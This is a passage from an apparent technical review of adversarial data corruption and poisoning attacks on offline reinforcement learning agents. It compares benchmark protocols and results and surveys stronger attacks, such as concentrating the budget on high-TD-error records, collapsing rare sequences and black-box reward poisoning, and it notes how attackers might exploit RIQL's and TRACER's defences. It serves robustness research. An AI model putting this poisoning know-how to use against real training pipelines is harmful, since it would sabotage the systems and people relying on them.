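| None | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| Uniform noise | −0.1 to 0.7 | −0.093 on average |
| Search from 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.36 |
| Search from 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.04 |

If z starts at a random point in the box, a quarter of the searches start above 0.5 and end at the wrong edge. Some of the others start too far to the right to reach −0.1 within 100 steps. The average value over all starting points is about −0.25, which is much lower than with uniform noise but well above −0.36.

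Running the search from two starts and keeping the lower result would cut the share of searches that end at the wrong edge from 25% to about 6%. Yang and colleagues describe only one start for each transition.

A Hopper state has 11 dimensions, so its box has 2¹¹ = 2,048 corners, and the critic's estimate may have several local maxima and minima inside it. The search follows the slope from its starting point and cannot detect whether a lower point exists elsewhere.

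### Details that change the strength of the attack

Yang and colleagues' paper doesn't specify where in the box z starts, whether the search rescales the gradient before each step, or whether the search clips corrupted actions to their legal range.

The rescaling of the gradient matters most. Projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers usually use only the gradient's sign, so every entry of z moves by 0.01 per step, as the one-dimensional example assumed. The other common choice is to multiply the raw gradient by 0.01, which makes steps large where the critic is steep and tiny where it is nearly flat.

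In the example, raw gradients would barely move the action. Starting from z = 0, the first step changes z by only 0.0016. After 100 steps, z is about −0.19, the action is 0.22 and its value is −0.076. Uniform noise is a stronger attack on average.

On Hopper the raw version could be stronger than the sign version, because a critic with estimates in the hundreds has steep slopes. If the estimate changes by 10 points per standard deviation, a raw step is 0.1 and the search moves from the centre of the box to its edge in ten steps. The raw version's step size therefore depends on the scale of a task's rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 would make the steps roughly 10 times larger without changing the task.

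The earlier papers don't settle which update rule the attack uses. Yang and colleagues cite the image-classifier work and a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues on disturbing an agent's observations. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) describes an attack, also made during testing, that uses an optimiser credited there to Zhang and colleagues. The optimiser adds random noise to the raw gradient at every step, then projects the result back into the allowed region. The noise would sometimes carry a search that started on the wrong side of a peak over to the other side. Anyone who rebuilds Yang and colleagues' attack from the paper's text has to choose among these rules, and should check the choice against the released code before comparing scores.

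Action limits matter more under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. If a recorded Hopper torque is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the perturbation box runs from 0.4 to 1.4, past the legal limit of 1. Uniform noise exceeds the limit 40% of the time, but a search that moves upward and clips only the perturbation z, not the resulting action, always ends at 1.4. The attack critic was not trained on torques above 1, so its low estimate there may be an extrapolation error rather than a sign that the torque is bad.

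### How far 100 steps can reach

With 100 steps of exactly 0.01, an entry of z can travel at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, while the box is 2ε wide. At ε = 1, an entry that starts at the centre can just reach either edge, but one that starts at an edge can get only as far as the centre.

As a simple example, suppose the critic's estimate is linear in each dimension, so its lowest point is always at an edge. The table shows what share of the largest possible reduction the search achieves on average for the two natural ways of starting z. The last row is for a much shorter search that a later study used.

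| Search | Scale ε | z starts at the centre | z starts at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 0.01 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 steps of 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 100 steps of 0.01 | 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 steps of 0.1 | 1 | 20% | 19% |

Raising ε without adding steps means the search can reach only a smaller fraction of the box. A study that doubles ε to make the test harder should also double the number of steps or their size. Otherwise, under this step rule, a search from the centre makes the same changes at ε = 2 as at ε = 1.

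### Size and direction

At the same ε, adversarial changes are usually larger than random ones as well as better aimed. A uniform draw between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, per dimension, while a corner of the box is ε from the centre in every dimension. For a Hopper state with ε = 1, a corner is 3.3 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 1.9 for a typical random change.

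The effect on the critic differs by much more. Suppose the attack critic's estimate changes by 10 points per standard deviation in each of the 11 dimensions. Moving to the worst corner lowers it by 110 points because the changes add up. Under uniform noise, the changes mostly cancel, so the estimate typically moves by about 19 points and is as likely to rise as to fall.

The adversarial change moves the estimate about 5.7 times as far as the random one (110 points versus 19). A factor of 1.7 comes from the larger size of the change and a factor of 3.3 from its direction. To separate the two effects, researchers could change each dimension by +ε or −ε with equal probability. These changes would be as large as the adversarial ones but would not need a critic, and in this example they would typically move the estimate by about 33 points.

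Another way to match the sizes is to give the random corruption a larger scale. Uniform noise with ε = 1.73 has the same root-mean-square size as a corner at ε = 1. The random tests that Yang and colleagues ran at ε = 2 are therefore closer in size to a full-strength adversarial test at ε = 1 than their main random tests are, which matters when comparing the damage.

The direction of the corruption matters less for actions. Under the same assumptions, Hopper's three torques would give a ratio of 3 instead of 5.7, and the ratio would be higher for a robot with more joints.

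### What the attacker has to know

To attack states, actions or next states, an adversary needs a complete clean copy of the dataset, enough computing power to train a good critic on it, and the ability to overwrite some of the records. The adversary doesn't need the simulator or any knowledge of the algorithm that will train on the corrupted data. Flipping rewards requires only the ability to overwrite them.

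An insider at the organisation that stores the data could meet these conditions. A failing sensor could produce such errors only by chance, so the adversarial tests are better read as tests of robustness to hostile tampering than to faulty equipment.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a practical attacker wouldn't know the learner's algorithm, since there are too many algorithms to list and an attacker can't easily predict what each will learn from altered data. The attack therefore assumes only that the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it finds nearly the best policy among those the dataset covers well, and designs false rewards for any such learner. Yang and colleagues' attack doesn't need to know the learner either, but it is cruder because it assumes that the learner's critic resembles the attack critic, so that a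 change that lowers the attack critic's estimate also misleads the learner's critic. An attack computed against the particular learner could drop the assumption that the two critics are similar.

The strength of an attack also depends on the quality of its critic. *RORL* (2022) tested its offline algorithm by attacking the observations of trained agents. On one Walker2d task under the largest attack, RORL beat EDAC by 37.3 points when each algorithm's own critic guided the attack on it, and by 51.2 points when the same critic guided both attacks. The paper's explanation is that EDAC's value function may not be smooth and can mislead an attacker. A search that follows local slopes can get stuck in small dips of a jagged function before it gets as far down as it would on a smooth one.

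That result comes from attacks during testing, and Yang and colleagues average over the ensemble, which may remove some of the jaggedness. Still, it is a reason to suspect that a smoother attack critic would produce more harmful data than EDAC does at the same c and ε.

### How later papers changed the procedure

| Study | Attack critic | Adversarial corruption of | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | EDAC, averaged | s, a, r, s′ | 100 steps of 0.01 |
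| Xu and colleagues | IQL | s, a, r | 100 steps of 0.01 |
| *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | A "baseline agent" | s; mixture of s, a and r | Projected gradient descent, steps not given |

Xu and colleagues keep the search but replace EDAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL). The two critics differ most in their estimates for altered actions. IQL trains its critic only on recorded actions, so its estimates for other actions are extrapolations. EDAC's training lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, so the search may prefer actions that are merely unusual. The two attacks could corrupt the same dataset quite differently, even at the same c and ε.

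Xu and colleagues' state attack makes the learner overvalue the altered pair, as in the Hopper example. When the data is stored as trajectories, each ŝ is also the next state of the preceding step, so the attack probably lowers that step's target as well.

The last row of the step table gives the search that He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. They study agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue to learn in the environment. They randomly corrupt next states in the fixed dataset. In the second phase, they corrupt the next state of each newly stored transition with a probability of 0.5, using an averaged EDAC critic and the same dynamics formula as Yang and colleagues, but with only two steps of 0.1.

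The short search probably saves time, because the attack runs repeatedly during training. If the steps use only the sign of the gradient, z moves by at most 0.2 in a box 2 wide. Starting from a random point would then give mostly random noise with a slight downward push, and starting from the centre would give only small changes. With raw gradients on Hopper, the task He and colleagues use for this test, two steps might be enough to reach the edge of the box. "Adversarial" corruption could therefore be anything from a mild disturbance to nearly the full attack.

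The sharpness-aware minimisation study doesn't name the algorithm behind its "baseline agent", but it is likely EDAC because the study's software builds on Yang and colleagues' code. In the 9% of transitions where the study's mixture corrupts both the state and the action, the description doesn't specify whether the search for a bad action evaluates actions in the true state or the corrupted one. The same question arises when Yang, Wang and colleagues apply adversarial corruption to all four components at once. The choice matters because a bad action for the corrupted state may be a reasonable one for the true state.

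## Does adversarial corruption do more damage than random noise?

Adversarial corruption does more damage on average. Yang and colleagues tested seven algorithms on the medium-replay data of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They corrupted one of four components at a time at c = 0.3 and ε = 1, first at random and then adversarially. All seven algorithms had a lower average score over the twelve combinations of robot and component when the corruption was adversarial. IQL averaged 43.6 under random corruption and 33.1 under adversarial corruption, and RIQL averaged 60.0 and 56.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial corruption is the harder test.

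The result looks different when the scores are split by component. Each cell below gives the average score across the three robots, first under random corruption and then under adversarial corruption.

| Algorithm | Observation | Action | Reward | Dynamics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 → 22.9 | 25.7 → 11.6 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 23.7 → 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 → 12.4 | 77.1 → 33.4 | 15.2 → 39.6 | 0.7 → 1.2 | 23.5 → 21.7 |
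| MSG | 2.1 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 21.9 | 20.3 → 26.6 | 7.2 → −0.3 | 17.0 → 13.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 → 48.3 | 50.8 → 19.0 | 57.6 → 38.3 | 9.9 → 1.0 | 35.5 → 26.6 |
| SQL | 3.3 → 6.1 | 64.1 → 31.3 | 42.6 → 59.6 | 25.0 → 10.7 | 33.8 → 26.9 |
| IQL | 33.5 → 34.4 | 63.3 → 31.0 | 59.1 → 57.8 | 18.6 → 9.3 | 43.6 → 33.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 → 52.2 | 72.7 → 53.8 | 70.5 → 65.0 | 57.6 → 54.0 | 60.0 → 56.2 |
| Mean of the seven | 17.8 → 26.1 | 56.0 → 28.9 | 41.3 → 44.4 | 20.4 → 14.2 | 33.9 → 28.4 |

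(Yang and colleagues print 25.8 as SQL's overall adversarial average, but its twelve scores average 26.9.)

Adversarial corruption did more damage than random noise to all seven algorithms when it changed actions, and less damage to all seven when it changed observations. Results were mixed for rewards, while adversarial corruption of next states did more damage in most cases.

The overall result comes mainly from corrupted actions. Averaged over the other three components, five of the seven algorithms score higher under adversarial corruption than under random noise. RIQL's average rises from 55.8 under random noise to 57.1 under adversarial corruption, and EDAC's rises from 5.6 to 17.7, while IQL's falls from 37.1 to 33.8 and CQL's from 30.4 to 29.2.

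Corrupting actions did the least harm under random noise, by a wide margin, but corrupting rewards did the least harm under adversarial corruption.

Some of these comparisons are not very informative because the scores under random corruption were already close to zero, the score of a policy that acts at random. With randomly corrupted observations, EDAC, MSG and SQL average between 1.0 and 3.3, so a harsher attack could hardly have lowered their scores. The same is true of EDAC with randomly corrupted next states.

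### Actions

Actions give the clearest result. In all 21 combinations of algorithm and robot, the score was lower under adversarial corruption.

Behaviour cloning shows the simplest part of the mechanism, because it only copies actions. Its average fell from 25.7 to 11.6. Uniform noise largely cancels out in a policy that learns averages. The adversarial search shifts torques in similar directions for similar postures, towards the actions the attack critic rates lowest, so these errors don't cancel. If the search reaches the edge of its allowed range, the average torque shifts by c · ε = 0.3 standard deviations in each dimension.

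In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the best action was 0.5, and the adversarial search moved the recorded action from 0.3 to −0.1. If 30% of the copies of this record change and the policy learns the average, it picks 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.18. The value of that action is −0.10, compared with −0.04 for the recorded one. With uniform noise, the average stays at 0.3.

Algorithms with a critic also overvalue the substituted action. In the example, the critic learns −0.04 for an action whose value is −0.36. Random noise puts the altered actions on both sides of the recorded one, which blurs the critic's estimates but leaves their peak in roughly the same place. Adversarial corruption moves the peak towards the altered actions, because they lie on the lower-value side.

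That would explain why EDAC had the largest drop, from 77.1 to 33.4. Following its critic made EDAC nearly immune to random action noise on Hopper, where it scored 100.8, but it scored only 25.7 under adversarial noise. The attack critic also came from EDAC, so the attack was optimized against a critic similar to the one it misled.

Adversarial changes are larger than random ones at the same ε, so size could account for some of the harm. A rough check is to compare adversarial changes to actions at ε = 1 with random changes at ε = 2, which are slightly larger. On Walker2d and Hopper, IQL averaged 72.5 with the random changes and 32.7 with the adversarial ones. Six of the seven algorithms did worse with the adversarial changes, so the direction of the change matters for those six. The exception is CQL, which scored 17.3 with the random changes and 29.6 with the adversarial ones.

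### Observations

When the state is altered, the search is for a posture in which the recorded torques have a low value. Under this corruption, every algorithm had a higher average score than under random noise. CQL's average rose the most, from 23.7 to 48.3. Of the 21 individual scores, 17 were higher.

Adversarial corruption can make the learner overvalue a bad posture, but this may matter little if a competent policy seldom enters that posture. Random noise tends to produce states closer to the original, which could interfere more with what the policy learns about ordinary postures.

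This explanation is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. It fits IQL, whose Hopper score rose when Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of the random noise. It doesn't fit CQL, whose Hopper score fell under the larger noise but rose from 42.8 to 78.0 under the adversarial attack. For CQL, the direction of the change must matter as well as the distance.

The attack may also partly offset the caution built into some algorithms. CQL, EDAC and RIQL all tend towards low value estimates, and records that attach a good outcome to a bad posture push those estimates up. These three gained the most, by 24.5, 11.5 and 12.8 points respectively, while IQL and behaviour cloning changed by about a point. Behaviour cloning has no critic, so its result suggests that the gains came through the value estimates rather than through imitation.

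Tuning may have added to RIQL's gain. Yang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each combination of robot, component and kind of corruption. On Walker2d with corrupted observations, they set the threshold above which its loss stops growing quadratically to 0.1 for random noise, where RIQL scored 28.4, and to 1.0 for the adversarial attack, where it scored 70.0. The change of threshold can't explain all of the gain, because the score of IQL, whose main settings stayed fixed, also rose on Walker2d, from 27.2 to 37.7.

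The effect isn't universal. On Hopper, adversarial observations lowered IQL's score from 52.0 to 32.8 and RIQL's from 62.4 to 50.8. The control suggested in the previous section, which randomly changes every dimension by +ε or −ε, would help separate the effects of the corruption's size and direction here.

### Rewards

Adversarial corruption changes rewards less than random corruption does, at least on Hopper. Flipping the sign of a reward of 3 creates an error of 6, while replacing it with a random draw creates an error of about 15 on average. EDAC and SQL had higher average scores with flipped rewards than with random ones (39.6 against 15.2 for EDAC, and 59.6 against 42.6 for SQL). CQL had a lower average score with flipped rewards, 38.3 against 57.6.

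One way to compare the two is to divide the average corrupted reward by the standard deviation, which measures how clearly the true reward shows through the errors. Among many copies of one transition with true reward r, the average after corruption is 0.7r with random draws and 0.4r with flips. Flips shrink the average more, but they also scatter the rewards less. For r = 3, the ratio is 0.22 with random draws and 0.44 with flips, so the true reward is about twice as clear in the flipped data. The ratios are equal when r is about 6.2, and above that random draws leave the clearer signal. At 7.3 points per step, a good HalfCheetah reward, the ratio is 0.51 with random draws and 0.44 with flips.

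This calculation fits EDAC and SQL, which improved or held steady on all three robots, but it orders the robots wrongly for the other algorithms. It predicts that flips should be mildest compared with noise on Hopper, where rewards are small, but flipped rewards were worse than random ones there for MSG, CQL, IQL and RIQL, and RIQL's score fell from 84.8 to 65.8. On HalfCheetah, where the calculation predicts little difference, flips were slightly milder than noise for IQL and RIQL and much milder for MSG (17.5 against 47.7).

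The shrinking signal may be part of the answer. Shrinking all rewards equally doesn't change the best policy, but an algorithm's fixed settings don't shrink with the rewards. IQL weights each recorded action by exp(β · A), where A is the amount by which Q exceeds V and β is 3 in Yang and colleagues' runs. An action with A = 1 gets a weight of 20, which falls to 8 if A shrinks to 0.7 and to 3.3 if A shrinks to 0.4. The policy then distinguishes less between good and bad actions and moves towards plain imitation, which scores only 19.5 on Hopper. CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions would similarly grow relative to the rewards. Small rewards would make these effects worse, which could explain why Hopper suffers most, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this in isolation.

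The formula does correctly predict that flips do more damage than random draws at ε = 2. Raising ε from 1 to 2 lowers the average reward under flips from 0.4r to 0.1r, which leaves almost no signal. At ε = 2, IQL's average score under reward corruption on Walker2d and Hopper was 23.8 with flips and 59.1 with random draws.

CQL's large drop comes mostly from HalfCheetah, where its score fell from 32.6 to −1.7. It also scored below zero there with adversarial actions and next states. Its random reward score had a margin of ±19.6, roughly what three successful runs and one failed run would produce, so CQL seems to have been unstable on this robot even under random noise.

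### Next states

Five of the seven algorithms did worse on average when the corruption of next states was adversarial rather than random, with SQL falling from 25.0 to 10.7 and IQL from 18.6 to 9.3. The other two were behaviour cloning, which ignores next states, and EDAC, which had already collapsed under random corruption.

The search looks for a next state with a low value, so the errors in the learner's targets mostly point downwards. Such errors build up through the chain of targets. As a simplified case, suppose that the learner's critic values each corrupted next state Δ points too low, and that the learner fits the average target exactly. Each pass through the target lowers the value by γcΔ, and over a long episode the reductions sum to

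γcΔ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.3, this is 29.7Δ. An error of 10 points per corrupted record would lower the value estimates by about 300, which is more than the value of 250 in the Hopper example. Random errors that average zero would not build up like this, although their spread would still disturb training. The reduction does harm because it is uneven, since an equal reduction everywhere wouldn't change the ranking of actions.

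Yang and colleagues observed something similar in IQL, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. Under dynamics corruption, this choice kept pushing the values down until they became hugely negative. A version of IQL with one critic performed better under this corruption but worse than the standard version under most other kinds. An attack that lowers targets on purpose would plausibly make the problem worse.

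RIQL's score fell slightly, from 57.6 to 54.0. Its loss function limits the influence of any single record, so a target that is 100 points too low has no more influence than one that is 20 points too low, provided both errors exceed the threshold. On Hopper its score rose from 51.5 to 65.7, although the second figure has a margin of ±21.1.

The gap between the two kinds of corruption would probably be wider if random noise did not already reduce some scores to nearly zero. On Hopper, IQL scored 1.3 under both kinds, and CQL scored below 1 under both. Finding out which kind does more harm to these algorithms would require a lower corruption rate.

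### What other experiments found

Several other sets of results can be used to check these patterns. Yang and colleagues also tested Decision Transformer (DT) and UWMSG. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested UWMSG again, along with their own TRACER, but their scores for the six other algorithms repeat the earlier paper's and so add no new evidence. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* retrained IQL and RIQL with three seeds, but its single-component tests corrupted only observations. Each cell again averages three robots and gives the score under random corruption first.

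| Algorithm and study | Observation | Action | Reward | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT, Yang and colleagues | 51.1 → 50.2 | 20.7 → 13.4 | 60.9 → 56.8 | same as observation |
| UWMSG, Yang and colleagues | 5.0 → 8.3 | 65.7 → 26.9 | 55.6 → 40.1 | 9.6 → 4.6 |
| UWMSG, Yang, Wang and colleagues | 7.3 → 7.7 | 47.0 → 23.3 | 52.8 → 36.4 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| TRACER, Yang, Wang and colleagues | 43.2 → 57.1 | 74.1 → 56.6 | 70.4 → 65.0 | 56.5 → 53.8 |
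| IQL, sharpness-aware minimisation study | 34.7 → 31.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| RIQL, sharpness-aware minimisation study | 33.5 → 43.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The action result holds in every row that tests it. UWMSG lost about half its score or more in both papers.

The evidence that adversarial corruption is milder than random corruption is weaker for observations. TRACER and the retrained RIQL did much better under the adversarial version, as RIQL did in the original tests, but DT and the retrained IQL did slightly worse. DT has no critic, so its result is consistent with the idea that the benefit works through value estimates. In both studies, IQL scored about 10 points higher with adversarial observations than with random ones on HalfCheetah, and 16 to 19 points lower on Hopper. "Milder for all seven" is true of the averages in one paper, but IQL's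 average combines gains and losses of similar size.

DT, UWMSG and TRACER scored lower with flipped rewards than with random ones, and much of the loss was again on Hopper. TRACER's Hopper score fell from 85.7 with random rewards to 64.3 with flipped ones. UWMSG's fell from about 61 to 24 in one paper and from about 61 to 30 in the other. On HalfCheetah, UWMSG and TRACER scored slightly higher with flipped rewards. Because this difference between robots appears in several kinds of algorithm, it is unlikely to be an accident of one algorithm's training.

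He and colleagues provide a check on the random half of the comparison. Before online training, they trained IQL and RIQL on randomly corrupted data with the same c and ε as Yang and colleagues, using five seeds and two million training steps instead of three million. For both algorithms, their average score for each corrupted component is within 4.4 points of the earlier paper's. For example, IQL scored 67.0 with corrupted actions (63.3 in the earlier paper) and 17.6 with corrupted next states (18.6).

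Individual scores agree much less closely. IQL's score on Hopper with corrupted observations is 75.8 in one paper and 52.0 in the other. RIQL's average with randomly corrupted observations is about 6 points lower in the sharpness-aware minimisation study than in Yang and colleagues' paper, and 10 lower than in He and colleagues'. Differences of less than about 5 points between random and adversarial corruption, such as IQL's on observations and rewards or RIQL's on next states, therefore don't show which is worse. The large drops with adversarial actions and CQL's gain on observations are far larger than 5 points.

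The results are more consistent for mixed corruption. When Yang, Wang and colleagues corrupted all four components, each of the seven algorithms with a critic scored lower on average under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. IQL went from 20.8 to 15.7, RIQL from 23.3 to 17.3, and TRACER from 28.5 to 20.6. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks do more damage than random noise, but most of the evidence comes from HalfCheetah, where TRACER fell from 33.0 to 19.7 and IQL from 24.8 to 11.1. On Walker2d, three algorithms scored higher under adversarial corruption. IQL rose from 12.4 to 16.6, and MSG and CQL rose from around zero to about 4.

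In the sharpness-aware minimisation study, when a mixture of states, actions and rewards was corrupted, IQL's score fell from 34.2 under random corruption to 13.8 under adversarial corruption, while RIQL's hardly changed (34.4 and 33.2). RIQL scored higher under adversarial than random corruption of observations, so its overall average was also higher under adversarial corruption (38.2 against 34.0).

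### Why the label is a poor guide to harm

In these protocols, "adversarial" describes how researchers altered the data, but the harm depends on how the learner uses the altered record. A low-value action becomes an example to imitate, while a low-value state is credited with too much value, an error that may seldom affect what the policy does.

Yang and colleagues propose something like a common measure of damage, which would make protocols easier to compare. Their cumulative corruption level ζ adds up the corruption over all N records, and they prove that the return IQL loses to corruption grows at most in proportion to √(ζ/N), apart from ordinary imitation errors. For rewards and next states, a record's contribution to ζ is the largest change corruption could make to its target under any possible value function. For states and actions, the contribution depends only logarithmically on how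 much the corruption alters the probability of each action in a state.

By this measure, random noise corrupts rewards more than the flip does. On a Hopper reward of 3, ζ is about 2.5 times as large for the noise, and the limit on the loss is about 1.6 times as high. The results for EDAC and SQL agree with this ranking, but those for CQL don't. The theorem allows for such a mismatch because it sets an upper limit on the loss for IQL and doesn't predict a score.

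For the other components, the measure can't distinguish random from adversarial corruption. It allows any value function, so a next state that differs slightly from the true one can count as much as one chosen to look disastrous. For actions, it captures the change in probabilities but not whether the substituted torques are good or bad, which the experiments show matters a great deal.

For rewards, at least, researchers could make random and adversarial corruption comparable by matching the average size of the errors. For a Hopper reward of 3, random draws from about ±11 would miss the true value by 6 on average, the same error as flipping the reward's sign. A test with that range would show how much of the difference between "random" and "adversarial" rewards comes from the choice of ±30.

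## How close does adversarial corruption come to the worst case?

When Yang and colleagues corrupted observations, their adversarial search did less damage on average than random noise to all seven algorithms. The noise and the search have the same limit of ε standard deviations per dimension, so an attacker bound by that limit could have used the noise. The search therefore can't be the worst attack the limit allows, at least for observations.

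### The two-level problem

An attacker who wants an agent to fail cares about the return that the finished policy earns in the real environment. Write D′ for a corrupted dataset, Alg(D′) for the policy that a learning algorithm produces from it, and J for a policy's true expected return. The worst case is then the solution to

minimise J(Alg(D′)) over every D′ within the budget

The budget might let an attacker change 30% of the transitions, each by at most one standard deviation per dimension. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* formulates the problem this way for rewards, and also requires one corrupted dataset to work against every algorithm in a class.

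The attacker's problem has two levels because choosing the data is an optimisation that contains another, the learner's training. The usual approach, described in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), is to train the model on the poisoned data, use the trained model to update the poison, and repeat. An attack computed this way against a particular algorithm is called an adaptive attack.

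Searching for the worst-case dataset takes a lot of computation. The attacker must train on each candidate dataset to measure its effect, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments a training run takes three million steps. Gradients would guide the search better than trial and error, but computing them requires differentiating through the whole training run. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that learn a model of their environment, identifies this as the main difficulty, because finding out how the learned policy responds to a change in the data requires solving linear systems and computing second derivatives, which are computationally demanding.

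In small problems, the attacker can work out which policy the learner will choose. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) reports attacks that make a learner adopt a policy the attacker chose, with only small changes to the data. According to *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the theory behind these attacks covers problems with finitely many states and actions and doesn't scale to neural networks. It also assumes that the learner finds the best possible policy, which cautious offline algorithms often don't do.

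### What the benchmark replaces

| | Worst case | Yang and colleagues' adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker lowers | The true return of the policy the learner produces | A fixed critic's estimate for the altered record (for rewards, a flipped sign) |
| Which transitions change | Those that do the most harm | A random draw |
| How the attacker plans the changes | All together | One record at a time |

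Because a fixed critic stands in for the learner, the observation attack can waste its changes on postures that the trained policy never enters.

The random draw spreads the damage evenly. Hopper's data may contain thousands of ordinary strides and only a few good recoveries from a stumble. Corrupting 30% of the transitions at random leaves about 70% of each kind intact, whereas an attacker who could choose which transitions to corrupt could ruin every recovery and still have most of the budget left.

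When corruption is planned one record at a time, the changes can cancel out. In the one-dimensional example from the section on the learned critic, a search that started at 0.3 moved the action to −0.1, while a search that started at 0.6 moved it to 0.7. If two copies of the record were moved to opposite edges, their average would be 0.3, the recorded action, and a policy that imitates averages would still learn that action. A joint plan would avoid this by moving both copies to the same edge.

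### Attacks that choose which records to alter

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate several of these effects. Their attacks use the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a record's target and the critic's current estimate. Records with large TD errors have more influence on the critic, so they argue that an attacker should concentrate the perturbation budget on those records.

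They also let the attacker divide one budget unequally across records. The attacker maximises the sum of |δᵢ|·εᵢ, where εᵢ is the size of the change to record i and δᵢ is its TD error, while limiting the sum of the εᵢ². The best size for each change is proportional to the size of the record's TD error. For two records with errors of 1 and 3 and a limit of 10 on the sum of squares, the best sizes are 1 and 3, which give 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. Two equal changes of 2.24 would use the same budget and give 8.9.

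The table shows raw returns on Walker2d when, apparently, the attacks altered 1% of the records at a scale of 0.5.

| Attack | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,718 | 1,779 |
| Random noise, random records | 3,152 | 1,746 |
| Gradient-based changes, random records | 2,129 | 1,587 |
| Gradient-based changes of one size, records with large TD errors | 929 | 1,291 |
| Gradient-based changes proportional to the TD error | 681 | 1,197 |

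The attack that makes gradient-based changes to randomly chosen records is the closest to Yang and colleagues' procedure, although it searches for changes that raise the TD error instead of changes that lower the critic's estimate. CQL lost 43% of its return under this attack and 75% when the attacker also chose which records to change.

This technical report gives no margins of error, and some of its results are inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues claim that the proportional attack did the most damage in every configuration, but in one CQL setting the attack with equal changes did more damage (859 against 924). For IQL, corrupting random records did more damage than corrupting chosen ones in the three settings that spread the budget most thinly. The proportional attack can also change a single record by more than the fixed limit allows, so part of its advantage comes from a looser constraint.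 The evidence for the gain from choosing records is stronger than the evidence for the proportional attack's advantage, since that gain appears in all seven settings for CQL and for two other cautious algorithms, BCQ and BEAR.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, corrupt short sequences instead of single records. They group similar state-action pairs into a few clusters (eight for Walker2d), describe each five-step sequence by the clusters it passes through, and find the sequences with the rarest patterns. They then alter those sequences slightly to match common patterns, which removes the rare behavior from the data.

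Changing 1% of the data in this way reduced average returns by 83% across four algorithms and four tasks, and by 90% when the attacker first extracted features with a trained agent. CQL's return on Walker2d fell from 3,132 to 438, and still fell to 952 when the attacker could see only 1% of the dataset.

The limit on each change is looser than it sounds, because each number in a state can move by up to 5% of the largest number in that state, rather than 5% of its own value. If the largest number in a Hopper state is a joint speed of 4 radians per second, the torso's height can change by up to 0.2 metres. That is two standard deviations if height has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, as in the invented figures used earlier.

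Even so, the results for behaviour cloning are surprising. Its Hopper return fell from 3,450 to 384, although it learns averages and 99% of the data was intact. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adversarial changes to 30% of the actions reduced its score by only about half. The datasets may differ, and a one-legged robot may depend heavily on a few rare recoveries, but the result needs independent replication. Zhou and colleagues didn't test IQL or RIQL.

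They did test one kind of joint planning, altering consecutive steps. At the 1% rate, this left CQL with a return of 478, compared with 539 for altering the same number of separate steps in the same selected sequences. Choosing consecutive steps therefore added only a little to the damage.

For rewards, *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the attacker the same budget, in total and per record, as randomly flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards. The attacker trains a bad policy on data with every reward inverted and five good policies on less distorted data. The attacker then raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy's choices and lowers them for actions close to the good policies' choices.

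Across six dataset-algorithm pairs, the average normalised score was 81.4 on clean data, 69.1 after random flips and 55.2 after the attack. With the same corruption budget, the attack lowered the score about twice as much as random flips did. On Walker2d medium-replay, random flips lowered IQL's score only from 80.2 to 78.7, while the attack lowered it to 31.9.

This still isn't the worst case, because the attacker knew nothing about the learner and always used a different algorithm. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, an older attack that promotes the actions of a random policy reduced IQL's score to 1.7, while the new attack reduced it to 37.8. Taking the most harmful tested attack for each pair lowers the average score from 55.2 to 47.4.

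None of these papers tested RIQL or TRACER. An adaptive attack on either would probably exploit its defence. RIQL limits the influence of each record with a large error, so an attacker might make many moderate changes in the same direction. TRACER gives less weight to records that look corrupted, so an attacker could make changes small enough to look ordinary.

### The theorists' adversary

Theoretical work usually removes the limit on the size of each change. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an adversary inspects the N clean transitions and replaces any εN of them with arbitrary values. Here ε is the fraction of transitions corrupted, which corresponds to c in the benchmarks, where ε means the size of each change. An ε of 1 in this model would let the adversary rewrite the entire dataset.

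Zhang and colleagues study problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Each episode has H steps, and the mean reward at each step is between 0 and 1. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of d·H·ε, even if the algorithm chooses how to collect the data and the adversary corrupts only rewards.

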